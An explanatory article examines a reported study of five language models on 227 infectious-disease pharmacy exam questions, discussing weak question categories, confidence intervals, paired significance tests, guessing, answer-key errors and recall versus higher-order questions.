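# How five language models scored on 227 infectious disease questions from pharmacy exams

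## The study and what it reported

Researchers gave 227 pharmacy exam questions about infectious disease to five large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer written prompts. The news site News-Medical reported the results on 9 November 2026. All five models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT-4o-mini scored highest at 91.2%. ChatGPT-4o-mini is the study's name for GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024.

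Accuracy, the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the examiners' answer, was significantly lower on four types of questions. Two were questions on medicinal chemistry (how a drug's chemical structure determines what it does in the body) and clinical microbiology (identifying disease-causing microbes and testing which drugs act on them). The other two were higher-order questions, which require a student to apply or weigh facts instead of just remembering them, and questions that contain an image.

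The top model scored 91.2%, or 207 of the 227 questions. In *AI Models Flunk Complex Pharmacy Exam Questions*, the physician Yusuf Yesil (2026) puts the average of the five models at around 90%, or roughly 204 questions. The top model's lead over the average was therefore about three questions, which could be due to chance.

### How an LLM answers an exam question

An LLM handles a multiple-choice question as it handles any other text. It splits the question and its options into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. From these it calculates how likely every possible next token is. It adds one token to the text, often the most likely one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The whole answer may be one token if the user requests only a letter, or several sentences and a letter if the user requests reasons.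 Unless somebody has connected the LLM to a search engine or a database, it works only from the prompt and the internal settings it acquired in training.

Many chat services add some randomness to the choice of each token, so the same model can answer B to a question once and C the next time. Models that accept images also convert the picture into numbers and process these together with the text.

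Scoring is simpler. Researchers compare the model's answers with the examiners' answer key. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Spanish Medical Intern Resident (MIR) Examination* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Each model took Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training, and the researchers calculated the percentage of the 210 questions on which its final answer matched the health ministry's official key. Only the final letter affects the mark, however muddled or sound the model's explanation is.

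### What the questions ask

Pharmacists have to know the drugs for infections caused by bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites, but most of the teaching concerns bacteria. IDStewardship's *Bugs and Drugs Test*, a 50-question practice test for pharmacy and medical students, covers drugs against all four but focuses heavily on antibacterials. The site recommends it for pharmacotherapy courses and the North American pharmacist licensing exam, among other things.

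Pharmacy students study the same antibiotic several times during their degree, each time as part of a different discipline. Licensing exams reflect this. The researcher Ying-Mei Wang tested two older OpenAI models on Taiwan's exam, which has a first stage on basic subjects, including pharmacology and pharmaceutical chemistry, and a second stage on clinical subjects, including pharmacotherapy. Four invented questions show how much the disciplines differ.

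**Pharmacology** is the study of how drugs act. A student might have to say which bacterial enzyme ciprofloxacin blocks: DNA gyrase, RNA polymerase, dihydrofolate reductase or transpeptidase. The answer is DNA gyrase, which bacteria need to copy their DNA. The wrong options are targets of other antibiotics (rifampicin, trimethoprim and the penicillins respectively), so a vague memory of the subject is not enough. Teachers call this a recall question because students only have to remember a fact to answer it. Almost any textbook on antibiotics states this fact in nearly the same words, so the question is about as favourable a case as an LLM can get.

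**Medicinal chemistry** covers the molecular structure of drugs and how it affects what they do. Suppose an exam shows the structure of amoxicillin, a common penicillin, with four parts numbered, and asks which part bacterial enzymes break to inactivate the drug. The answer is the beta-lactam ring, a square of three carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. The ring is strained, so it opens easily. When it reacts with transpeptidase, the enzyme that cross-links the bacterial cell wall, it opens and disables the enzyme, which kills the bacterium. Resistant bacteria make another enzyme, beta-lactamase, that opens the ring first. A student who knows all this still has to find the ring in the drawing. An examiner could also test the same chemistry in words alone.

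**Clinical microbiology** starts in the laboratory. For example, a blood sample grows clusters of round bacteria that hold the purple Gram stain, produce coagulase (an enzyme that clots plasma) and survive the antibiotic cefoxitin. Which drug should the laboratory report as ineffective: vancomycin, linezolid, daptomycin or cefazolin? The clusters, stain and coagulase together point to *Staphylococcus aureus*. Survival in cefoxitin marks the strain as MRSA, which resists nearly all drugs with a beta-lactam ring. Cefazolin is the only option with that ring, so it is the answer. Each step is easy, but a mistake at any of them can lead to the wrong answer.

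Perkins, Anderson and Spies (2025) had already reported, in *Retrieval-augmented generation salvages poor performance from large language models*, that LLMs did badly on multiple-choice microbiology questions and improved when they could consult reference documents before answering. The letter also warns that a plausible but false answer in clinical microbiology can lead someone to misidentify the organism.

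**Pharmacotherapy**, finally, is the choice, dosing and monitoring of drugs for a patient. For example, a student might have to choose which of four antibiotics is most likely to cause dangerous bleeding in a woman who has a simple bladder infection and takes warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The options are nitrofurantoin, fosfomycin, cefalexin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. All four can treat a bladder infection, but trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin in the liver, so the level of warfarin in the blood rises and the blood clots less readily. The question is easy, but it is higher-order because the student has to connect a fact about an antibiotic with a fact about this patient.

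Yesil does not list pharmacology or pharmacotherapy among the weak areas. The absence of pharmacotherapy is a little surprising, since so many of its questions describe a patient and higher-order questions were a weak area. Perhaps the exam's treatment questions mostly tested recall ("what is the usual first choice for ...?"), or perhaps the researchers divided the subjects differently.

The four weak areas also overlap. The amoxicillin question counts as both medicinal chemistry and an image question, and the blood culture question counts as both clinical microbiology and higher-order. If the models mainly failed at reading drawings of molecules, that one problem would lower their scores on both medicinal chemistry and image questions. The researchers could check this by comparing scores on medicinal chemistry questions with and without a drawing, if the exam had enough of each.

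### The design

Yesil calls the findings retrospective, which presumably means that the researchers used exam questions already written for students. The article does not name the researchers, the journal or the other four models. It also omits the source of the questions, the model versions, the test dates, the prompts, the number of runs, the handling of images, the statistical tests and the accuracy in each category.

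Some of these details could change what the result means, as a comparison with another exam study shows. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026), which appeared eleven days before News-Medical's report, tested LLMs on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training, including the one for pharmacists. Its abstract alone gives the number of valid questions (839) and names the models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Each of these six setups answered the exams once with a neutral prompt and once with an expert prompt, for a total of twelve configurations.

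The missing information matters most for questions with images. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón compared image questions where the model had received the picture with those where it hadn't. Accuracy was lower than on other questions in both cases, but much lower when the picture was missing. In the 2025 study of the Spanish medical exam, models that accept images got the pictures, and text-only models got written descriptions. Wang left out questions with graphics. If the researchers in the November study pasted in only the words, a question about a numbered drawing would have been nearly unanswerable, and the low score wouldn't measure the models' ability to read a structure. Yesil writes that the models "struggled to interpret visual inputs like chemical structures", which suggests that they did receive the pictures, but it would be good to have the researchers confirm this.

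Language models choose tokens partly at random, so a model that leads by three questions in one run may come second in the next. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón used a single run, and they state that their margins of error leave out the variation between runs. If the November study also used a single run, ChatGPT-4o-mini's first place means little. If each model answered the exam five or ten times and ChatGPT-4o-mini came first nearly every time, its lead on these questions is probably real, though still small.

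Test dates matter because companies update their models and journals are slow to publish. *Accuracy, readability, and bias of GPT-4o mini responses to oculoplastic patient questions* covers the same OpenAI model, with questions about eyelid surgery and related treatments. It uses answers from 16 September 2024, about two years before its authors revised the manuscript. The pharmacy answers could be just as old. Yesil calls the five models "leading", but the only one the pharmacy article names, GPT-4o mini, was small and cheap even when it was new.

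### "Flunk"

Yesil writes in the article's headline that AI models flunk complex pharmacy questions, and in the text that their precision "crumbles" on drug chemistry and visual data and their performance "dropped sharply" in the four weak areas. The article gives no score for any of these areas. Its only accuracy figures are the average of around 90% and ChatGPT-4o-mini's 91.2%, both for the whole exam.

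"Significantly lower" does not justify this language. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one that large, so a significantly lower score can still be good. Two invented breakdowns of ChatGPT-4o-mini's result illustrate this. Both total 207 correct answers out of 227, and the difference is statistically significant in both.

| Invented breakdown | Weak category | All other questions |
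|---|---|---|
| A: 100 higher-order questions | 84 of 100 (84%) | 123 of 127 (97%) |
| B: 40 image questions | 27 of 40 (68%) | 180 of 187 (96%) |

The published totals fit either breakdown. In breakdown A, the model does clearly worse on higher-order questions but still gets a mark most students would be happy with. In breakdown B, it misses about a third of the image questions, and a strict teacher might well fail it.

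ChatGPT-4o-mini made only 20 mistakes in the entire exam, so it can have got fewer than half the questions right only in a category with fewer than 40 questions. The image and medicinal chemistry categories could well be that small, since an infectious disease exam may contain only a couple of dozen questions of either kind. The higher-order category is less likely to be, unless the exam consisted almost entirely of recall questions. The word in the headline is therefore least likely to be true of the "complex" questions to which Yesil applies it.

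Yesil also treats the 10% error rate on the exam questions as a forecast for the clinic, where it would mean wrong doses, missed interactions and the wrong antibiotic. The advice to keep a human in charge of treatment decisions is sensible, but the exam score alone can't support the forecast because it counts all errors equally. An error about which enzyme ciprofloxacin blocks would rarely harm a patient, while an error about warfarin could kill one.

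## What a score of 91.2% means

If the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o-mini each question once, each of its 207 right answers added 0.44 percentage points to its score. One more right answer would have raised the score to 91.6%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 90.7%.

The score is exact for these 227 questions, but most readers want to know how well the model answers infectious disease questions of this kind in general. The model might have scored slightly higher or lower on another exam covering the same subjects.

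### The margin of error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The model has some true accuracy on the whole pool. A confidence interval is the range of true accuracies compatible with its score on the sample.

The simplest formula for a 95% interval takes the score *p* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. For ChatGPT-4o-mini this gives 87.5% to 94.9%. The formula works badly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answered 20 out of 20 questions correctly, its interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if 20 questions could prove that it never makes mistakes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead for this reason. *CogniLoad* (2025), which presents a reasoning test for LLMs,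 gives the formula:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 207/227 and *n* = 227, the interval is 90.5% plus or minus 3.7 points, or 86.8% to 94.2%. Its middle is a little below 91.2% because the formula shifts every score towards 50%, and the shift is larger when there are fewer questions. For the model with 20 out of 20, the interval is now a more sensible 84% to 100%.

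The "95%" means that if researchers drew many exams from the same pool and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Longer exams give narrower intervals, but halving the width takes about four times as many questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for a test of 1,273 questions. On a test that long, a score of 91.2% would have an interval of 89.5% to 92.6%, which is still about three points wide.

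The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Exams often ask several questions about one patient, and a model that misunderstands the case may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the margin of error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. A pharmacy exam with a few short cases would need a much smaller correction, but 86.8% to 94.2% is probably the narrowest interval anyone should quote for this score.

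### Is the top model really the best?

If the five models averaged exactly 90%, the runner-up got at least 204 questions right, so ChatGPT-4o-mini led by at most three.

Checking whether the two models' confidence intervals overlap isn't enough to compare them, because it treats the models as if they had taken different exams. They answered the same questions, and LLMs tend to get the same ones right. In the Spanish study by García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, all twelve configurations answered the same 668 of 828 questions correctly, so those questions can't help rank them.

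McNemar's test therefore uses only the questions on which one model is right and the other is wrong. Here is a hypothetical case with a three-question lead:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o-mini right** | 199 | 8 |
| **ChatGPT-4o-mini wrong** | 5 | 15 |

ChatGPT-4o-mini has 207 right answers and its rival 204, but they differ on just 13 questions, which split 8 to 5. If the models were equally good, each of the 13 would be like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates how often 13 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 5, in either direction:

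$$P = 2 \times \frac{\binom{13}{8} + \binom{13}{9} + \dots + \binom{13}{13}}{2^{13}} = 2 \times \frac{2380}{8192} \approx 0.58$$

Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 58% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%.

There is also an approximate version for larger numbers. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it as

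$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

and the larger the result, the stronger the evidence of a difference. For 8 and 5 it is 4/13, or 0.31, which again corresponds to a p-value of about 0.58.

The 8-to-5 split is invented, but a three-question lead would not be statistically significant with any split. At best, ChatGPT-4o-mini got three questions right that its rival missed, and missed none that its rival got right. Three coins all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the p-value would be 0.25. To be significantly better on a single run, a model needs a lead of at least six questions (six to none, p = 0.03), and usually more. With 13 disputed questions, it would have to win 11, a lead of nine.

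Much larger leads can also fail the test. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compares ways of getting LLMs to reason through logic and mathematics problems. In one comparison, the paper's own method was right on 26 problems that the best alternative got wrong, and wrong on 15 that the alternative got right. That lead of 11 problems had a p-value of 0.117.

ChatGPT-4o-mini may still be slightly better than the runner-up, but 227 questions are too few to tell. If the two models kept disagreeing as often as in the table, and each was right in the same share of those disagreements, researchers would need roughly 2,600 questions for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

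### Comparing all the models at once

Five models make ten possible pairs, and testing every pair creates a new problem. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal, so the chance of at least one false alarm is higher than 5%. Researchers therefore often start with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to any number of models and asks whether they differ at all:

$$Q = \frac{k(k-1)\sum_j (G_j - \bar{G})^2}{\sum_i L_i(k - L_i)}$$

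Here *k* is the number of models, *G<sub>j</sub>* is the number of questions model *j* got right, *Ḡ* is the average of these totals, and *L<sub>i</sub>* is the number of models that got question *i* right. The numerator grows as the models' scores spread out. The denominator measures how much the models disagree on individual questions, so a question that all of them get right, or all get wrong, adds nothing to it.

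Suppose the five models got 207, 205, 204, 203 and 201 questions right and disagreed on 37 questions, splitting one against four on 23 and two against three on 14. The numerator of Q is then 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 and the denominator is 23 × 4 + 14 × 6 = 176, so Q is about 2.3. With five models, Q has to exceed about 9.5 to be significant.

Collins and colleagues used the test to compare 15 LLMs on 145 practice questions from the Board of Pharmacy Specialties, the US body that certifies pharmacists in fields such as transplantation and nuclear pharmacy. The models averaged 86.2%, or 125 correct answers. Perplexity AI scored lowest, at 79.3%, and Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-5, scored highest, at 91.7%, a gap of 18 questions. Q was 46.3, which would be very unlikely if the models were equally accurate (p < 0.001).

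A significant Q does not identify which models differ, so Collins and colleagues compared pairs with McNemar's test. Fifteen models make 105 pairs. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, and report four significant differences. Copilot with GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 each beat Perplexity, and Copilot with GPT-5 beat an earlier Copilot that ran GPT-4.1. The results therefore separate the top of the table from the bottom, but give little reason to prefer the first model to the second or third.

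Differences between scores in pharmacy exam studies are often not statistically significant. *Performance of large language models on the Turkish Pharmacy Specialty Examination* (Balaban, Erbay and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between scores of 92.9%, 90.5% and 89.3% (p = 0.584).

Even a very large test can fail to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas (2026, *evalci*) reanalysed the published scores of nine LLMs on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, about 62 times as many as the pharmacy exam. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. One was the 0.8-point gap between the top two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so couldn't pair the models' answers question by question. A paired test might have separated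 more of the models.

### Small groups of questions

The overall score is based on 227 questions. The scores for images, medicinal chemistry and the other weak areas are based on fewer, so their margins of error are much larger. If the exam had 20 image questions and ChatGPT-4o-mini got 15 right, its score would be 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 53% to 89%. The model could then be of little use with images or nearly as good with them as it is overall.

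The difference could still be statistically significant. In this hypothetical case, the model would have answered 192 of the other 207 questions correctly, or 93%. Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups of questions, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The researchers could then report that accuracy was significantly lower on image questions, even though they would have only a vague idea of how much lower.

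Researchers also need to correct for the number of categories they test. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one result is significant. Four false positives would be very unlikely, so the weak areas in the November study are probably not all due to chance, but any one of them could be.

Collins and colleagues had the same difficulty. They had 145 questions for 14 specialties, or about ten each, so one question could move a model's score in a specialty by about ten points. They found significant differences between models in only two specialties, transplantation and nuclear pharmacy. With so few questions, the lack of significant differences in the other twelve is very weak evidence that the models are equally good in them.

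### Guessing

On questions with four options, a model that picked at random would get 25% right, or about 57 of the 227. ChatGPT-4o-mini scored far above that, but lucky guesses may have raised its score a little. If all 20 of its wrong answers came from blind guesses among four options, it would have guessed about 27 times and been right by luck about seven times. Without those lucky guesses, its score would be 88% rather than 91%. This correction is only rough, because models can often rule out an option or two and so rarely guess blindly.

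Badly written questions make guessing easier. Examiners tend to word the right answer more carefully, which makes it longer. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found that always picking the longest option would have scored 34.6% on the Spanish exams. But they found no clear sign that clues like this explained the LLMs' high scores.

### Repeated runs

Randomness in an LLM's answers can alone produce a gap of a few questions. If ChatGPT-4o-mini were right half the time on 15 questions and always answered the rest the same way, two runs would typically differ by two or three correct answers, which is about the size of ChatGPT-4o-mini's lead over the other models.

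In practice, models may be more consistent than this. In *When AI models take the exam*, Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues (2025) gave five LLMs the final exams of four courses at a Spanish medical school, then repeated the exams one to seven days later. In infectious diseases, agreement between the two runs was between 0.92 and 1.00 for every model, where 1 means identical results. The lowest agreement in any course was 0.79, for DeepSeek R1 in respiratory medicine.

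Averaging several runs reduces this source of error. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Two runs reduce the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and four runs by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Models as steady as those in the Spanish study would gain less.

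Researchers can also misuse repeated runs. Five runs of the pharmacy exam would give 1,135 answers, but to only 227 questions. Putting 1,135 into the formula would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Researchers can also get steadier scores by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. Miller advises against doing this just for steadier scores, since it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the result.

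### Faulty questions

Some of the 20 answers marked wrong may be defensible. For example, a question about the first-choice drug for a simple bladder infection might list both nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin. Many guidelines recommend either, but the answer key allows only one. Keys also go out of date as bacteria become resistant and guidelines change.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more for a high score than for a low one. If the key were wrong on five questions and ChatGPT-4o-mini had given the better answer each time, those five would be a quarter of its recorded errors, and its true accuracy would be 93.4%. For a model with 100 errors, they would be only 5%. A faulty question can also raise a model's score if the model makes the same mistake as the examiner.

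The remedy is to have experts read the wrong answers. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* took this approach with four LLMs and 437 questions. Two examiners reviewed all 1,748 responses together and recorded whether the model had made something up or the question had caused confusion. A pharmacist could review ChatGPT-4o-mini's 20 errors in an afternoon or less.

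### Compared with whom?

Whether 91.2% is a good score depends on how hard the exam was. If the average pharmacy student got 95%, 91.2% would be mediocre. Yesil reports no student scores to compare it with.

Comparing a model's score with students' scores can make it much easier to interpret. In the study by Ros-Arlanzón and colleagues, students averaged 4.28 out of 10 in infectious diseases, their worst result in the four courses, while the five LLMs averaged 9.43. The best student scored 7.85, lower than the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 8.75.

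These marks are not percentages of right answers. The medical school deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer in infectious diseases and nothing for a blank:

$$\text{Mark} = (\text{right} - 0.25 \times \text{wrong}) \times \frac{10}{\text{questions}}$$

A student who answered every question and scored 4.28 got 54% right. A student who left some blank could get the same score with as few as 43% right. The models' 9.43 corresponds to about 95% right, since they left nothing blank, although they were told in the prompt about the penalty and advised to skip questions when unsure. By the same formula, ChatGPT-4o-mini's 207 right and 20 wrong answers would score 8.9.

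The gap between students and models is so large that statistical subtleties hardly matter, though the comparison covers only one medical school and the models had no time limit. Among the models, McNemar's test showed no significant difference between any two in infectious diseases. The pair closest to significance was OpenAI's o1 and Gemini, with marks of 9.88 and 8.75 and a p-value of 0.074. That value is consistent with o1 correctly answering five questions that Gemini got wrong, with no questions the other way around.

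These results come from medical students who took an exam with different questions, so we can't use them to infer how pharmacy students would have done on the 227 pharmacy questions. Scores from other LLM studies have the same limitation. Copilot scored 91.7% on the specialty questions, close to ChatGPT-4o-mini's 91.2%, but the specialty questions may have been much harder.

Pass rates can't substitute for scores either. The Board of Pharmacy Specialties publishes the pass rate for each of its exams. In one group of 41 candidates for transplant pharmacy certification, 20 passed. This suggests that the exam is hard, but it doesn't show how far below the pass mark the other 21 scored.

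A person and a model with the same score on the same exam may have different weaknesses. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón compared how often human candidates and LLMs got each question right. The correlation was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the questions had the same order of difficulty for both. A teacher can assume that a student who gets 91% knows the basics and slipped on the difficult questions, but that assumption is less safe for an LLM.

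The best comparison would be with the students who took the pharmacy exams. If the questions came from past exams, the school may still have the students' marks, perhaps for each question.

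## Recall, application and reasoning

The models in the November study did worse on higher-order questions than on recall questions. Earlier studies of pharmacy exams found the same pattern, sometimes with a far wider gap. This suggests that the models can recall facts but reason badly with them, though a model can also miss a higher-order question because it lacks a fact or because the answer key is debatable.

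### Bloom's taxonomy

Teachers often classify exam questions with Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks that the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and several colleagues published in 1956. The revised version of 2001 has six levels:

| Level | Example task about levofloxacin, an antibiotic |
|---|---|
| Remember | Name a bacterium that levofloxacin kills |
| Understand | Explain why levofloxacin builds up in people with kidney disease |
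| Apply | Work out the dose for a patient with kidney disease |
| Analyse | Find the drug on a patient's list that stops levofloxacin tablets from working |
| Evaluate | Judge whether a trial justifies a shorter course of treatment |
| Create | Write a treatment plan for a patient with several infections |

Multiple-choice exams mostly test the first four levels. Researchers often merge the levels into two groups, recall and higher-order, but they don't all divide them the same way. An "understand" question could count as either.

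Examiners set a question's level by what a student has to do to answer it. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models* (Tran, Le and Phan, 2025) describes a typical procedure, in which subject experts set the level of each question and two other teachers review it. A question's length is a poor guide to its level. A question that describes a patient with pneumonia for ten lines is still a recall question if the student only has to name the enzyme that levofloxacin blocks.

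The level also depends on what the student has seen before. A student whose lecturer went through almost the same case a week earlier may simply remember the answer. An LLM that has processed thousands of practice cases in training may do the same.

### From a fact to a patient

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. A recall question on it could be "Which drug works against *P. aeruginosa*: amoxicillin, doxycycline, cefalexin or levofloxacin?" The answer is levofloxacin.

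An examiner could turn the same topic into a case. A 68-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg has a kidney infection with *P. aeruginosa*. Laboratory tests show that levofloxacin and piperacillin-tazobactam both work against her strain. Her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is steady at 2.0 mg/dL, roughly twice normal. Penicillin once gave her anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Which treatment is best?

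- Ceftriaxone 1 g every 24 hours
- Piperacillin-tazobactam at a reduced dose
- Levofloxacin 750 mg every 24 hours
- Levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 hours

Knowing which drugs work against *P. aeruginosa* now rules out only ceftriaxone. The student has four more things to do:

1. Recognise piperacillin as a penicillin and reject it because of the allergy.
2. Estimate how well the patient's kidneys work.
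3. Remember that the kidneys remove levofloxacin from the body, and how far apart the doses should be at this level of kidney function.
4. Put all of this together and choose the last option.

For the kidney estimate, pharmacists commonly use the Cockcroft–Gault formula. It gives the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute, with a factor of 0.85 for women:

$$\frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}} \times 0.85 = \frac{72 \times 60}{72 \times 2.0} \times 0.85 = 25.5 \text{ mL/min}$$

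The US prescribing information for levofloxacin recommends 750 mg every 48 hours when the result is between 20 and 49.

Much of this is still memory. A model that never learned the 48-hour rule could reason perfectly and still choose the wrong option.

### Pharmacy students against older models

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 210 questions from six exams in two pharmacy courses. One course covered nonprescription treatments for problems such as heartburn and allergies, and the other covered cardiology, neurology and critical care. According to the university's *Head-to-head against AI, pharmacy students won* (2025), ChatGPT averaged 53 across the exams and the students averaged 82. ChatGPT answered 80% of the recall questions correctly but only 44% of the application questions.

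The model's overall accuracy was 51%, so only about a fifth of the questions can have tested recall. If half had, the model would have scored about 62%. Students may also have found the application questions harder, but the university doesn't give separate student scores for the two types.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored recall and application questions separately in *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance on critical care*. They gave five models 219 questions from two US pharmacy schools, 51 on recall and 168 on application, and ran each model five times. All five did better on recall. The best, ChatGPT-4, got 87% of the recall questions right and 67% of the application questions.

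Yang and colleagues also tried two ways of improving ChatGPT-4 on the 120 questions that had student results. In one, they put five worked examples in the prompt and took the most common answer from five attempts. In the other, they built a custom version, PharmacyGPT, from pharmacy course materials.

| | Recall | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 84% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 84% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4 with worked examples and voting | 93% | 69% |
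| PharmacyGPT | 90% | 69% |

The students did almost as well on application as on recall, while ChatGPT-4 scored 24 points lower on application than on recall. The recall scores are uncertain because the overall percentages imply only about 25 to 30 recall questions. ChatGPT-4 with worked examples and voting therefore beat the students on recall by two or three questions.

The basic prompt may have lowered the models' scores. Yang and colleagues told them to state the answer before explaining it. An LLM writes its response from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't improve that answer.

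These results are now out of date. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, a meta-analysis of 41 articles on biomedical exams, reports average accuracy of 59% for GPT-3 and 3.5, 82% for GPT-4, and 90% for OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o1.

### Levels and calculations

Tran and colleagues tested a closer relative of ChatGPT-4o-mini. They wrote 120 questions, 40 each on therapeutics, biostatistics and pharmaceutical calculations, with ten at each of four Bloom levels in every subject. ChatGPT 3.5 answered them in February 2024, ChatGPT 4o in May and June 2024, and Gemini 2.5 in July and August 2025. Here are the numbers of fully correct answers out of 30:

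| | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 23 | 27 | 28 |
| Understand | 22 | 28 | 25 |
| Apply | 18 | 25 | 24 |
| Analyse | 15 | 22 | 22 |

All three models did worst on analysis. For ChatGPT 4o alone, the drop from 27 to 22 could be due to chance (p = 0.18 by Fisher's exact test), but the pattern is fairly consistent across the models.

The three models' combined total fell from 78 correct answers at the lowest level to 59 at the highest. Calculations accounted for 14 of the 19-answer drop, therapeutics for five and biostatistics for none. ChatGPT 4o got 39 of the 40 therapeutics questions right and ChatGPT 3.5 got 24, but on calculations they got 27 and 26, and Gemini got 28.

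Calculations are a plausible weakness, since an LLM without a calculator produces the digits of a dose one token at a time, as it produces words. But Tran and colleagues also made the calculation questions fill-in-the-blank, while the other questions had four options. With options, a model whose result matches none of them has a chance to correct it, or at least to pick the nearest number. The study therefore can't separate the difficulty of the arithmetic from the lack of options.

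Newer models still make occasional calculation errors. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave five models 100 questions in English and Turkish in February 2026. Each model was in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. The models made only 23 errors in 1,000 answers, but five of these were the same wrong number for a single calculation. A woman whose mother carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy has a 1 in 2 chance of carrying it herself. If she has three healthy sons, the chance falls to 1 in 9, because a carrier would probably have had an affected son.

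### Does a low score mean poor reasoning?

Questions with more steps give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model gets each of the five steps in the levofloxacin case right 98% of the time, and one of those steps is recalling which drugs work. It would score 98% on the recall question but only about 90% on the case (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), even though it is equally good at every step. The gap would show only that the case is longer and harder.

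Even strong models score lower on harder questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, which covers 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.4% of the easy questions right, 97.3% of the moderate ones and 93.2% of the difficult ones.

Yang and colleagues report that students scored about the same on recall and application questions, which is evidence against difficulty being the only reason for the gap in the models' scores. But the students' teachers had trained them to make the decisions tested in the application questions. Yang and colleagues also found that the questions students did poorly on were often different from those the models did poorly on, so a question can be easy for a trained student and hard for an LLM.

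Missing knowledge probably explains part of the gap between ChatGPT-4 and the students on application questions. PharmacyGPT, the version with course materials, scored nine points higher on these questions than ChatGPT-4 with the basic prompt, closing almost half the gap. Course materials mainly supply facts and local conventions, but they may also have contained cases similar to the exam questions.

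Local guidelines matter especially for antibiotics, because resistance differs from country to country. *GP or ChatGPT?* tested six LLMs on 24 invented patients, with the country stated, against the prescribing guidelines of Ireland, the UK, the US and Norway. The models often failed to cite the right guideline, and for Norway they cited it in at most 13% of cases. An exam question about first-choice treatment may therefore have different correct answers in Norway and the US. A model that gives the American answer to a Norwegian question lacks the local knowledge, but it may have reasoned well from the American guideline.

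Disputed answer keys are another possible explanation, especially for questions that ask for the "best" treatment. In the largest recent test, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) ran fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions. The twelve models it examined closely all missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. Another LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the 107 keys for the study and judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. This supports the explanation less than the counts suggest, because no doctors checked the verdicts and LLMs can make the same mistakes as each other.

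However, the questions that every model got wrong were rarely patient cases. They made up 4.8% of a set from Indian medical entrance exams, where most questions test a single fact, and only 0.9% of a set of patient cases from the US medical licensing exam. Teachers at one pharmacy school may check their case questions less thoroughly than a national examining body does, so disputed answer keys could still matter more in the November study.

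All fourteen models also scored higher on the American cases than on the Indian facts. The best model score was 94.7% on the cases and 83.8% on the facts, compared with published human expert scores of 87% and 90%. These are different exams, and the American one may be better represented in training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that application is easier than recall for current models. It does show that a patient case isn't necessarily hard for an LLM and that an obscure fact can be harder.

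The same result weakens the idea that long questions confuse the models, at least the recent ones, because the American questions begin by describing a patient. ChatGPT-4o-mini could be more easily distracted. Researchers could check this by adding an irrelevant patient history to recall questions and seeing whether the model's accuracy falls.

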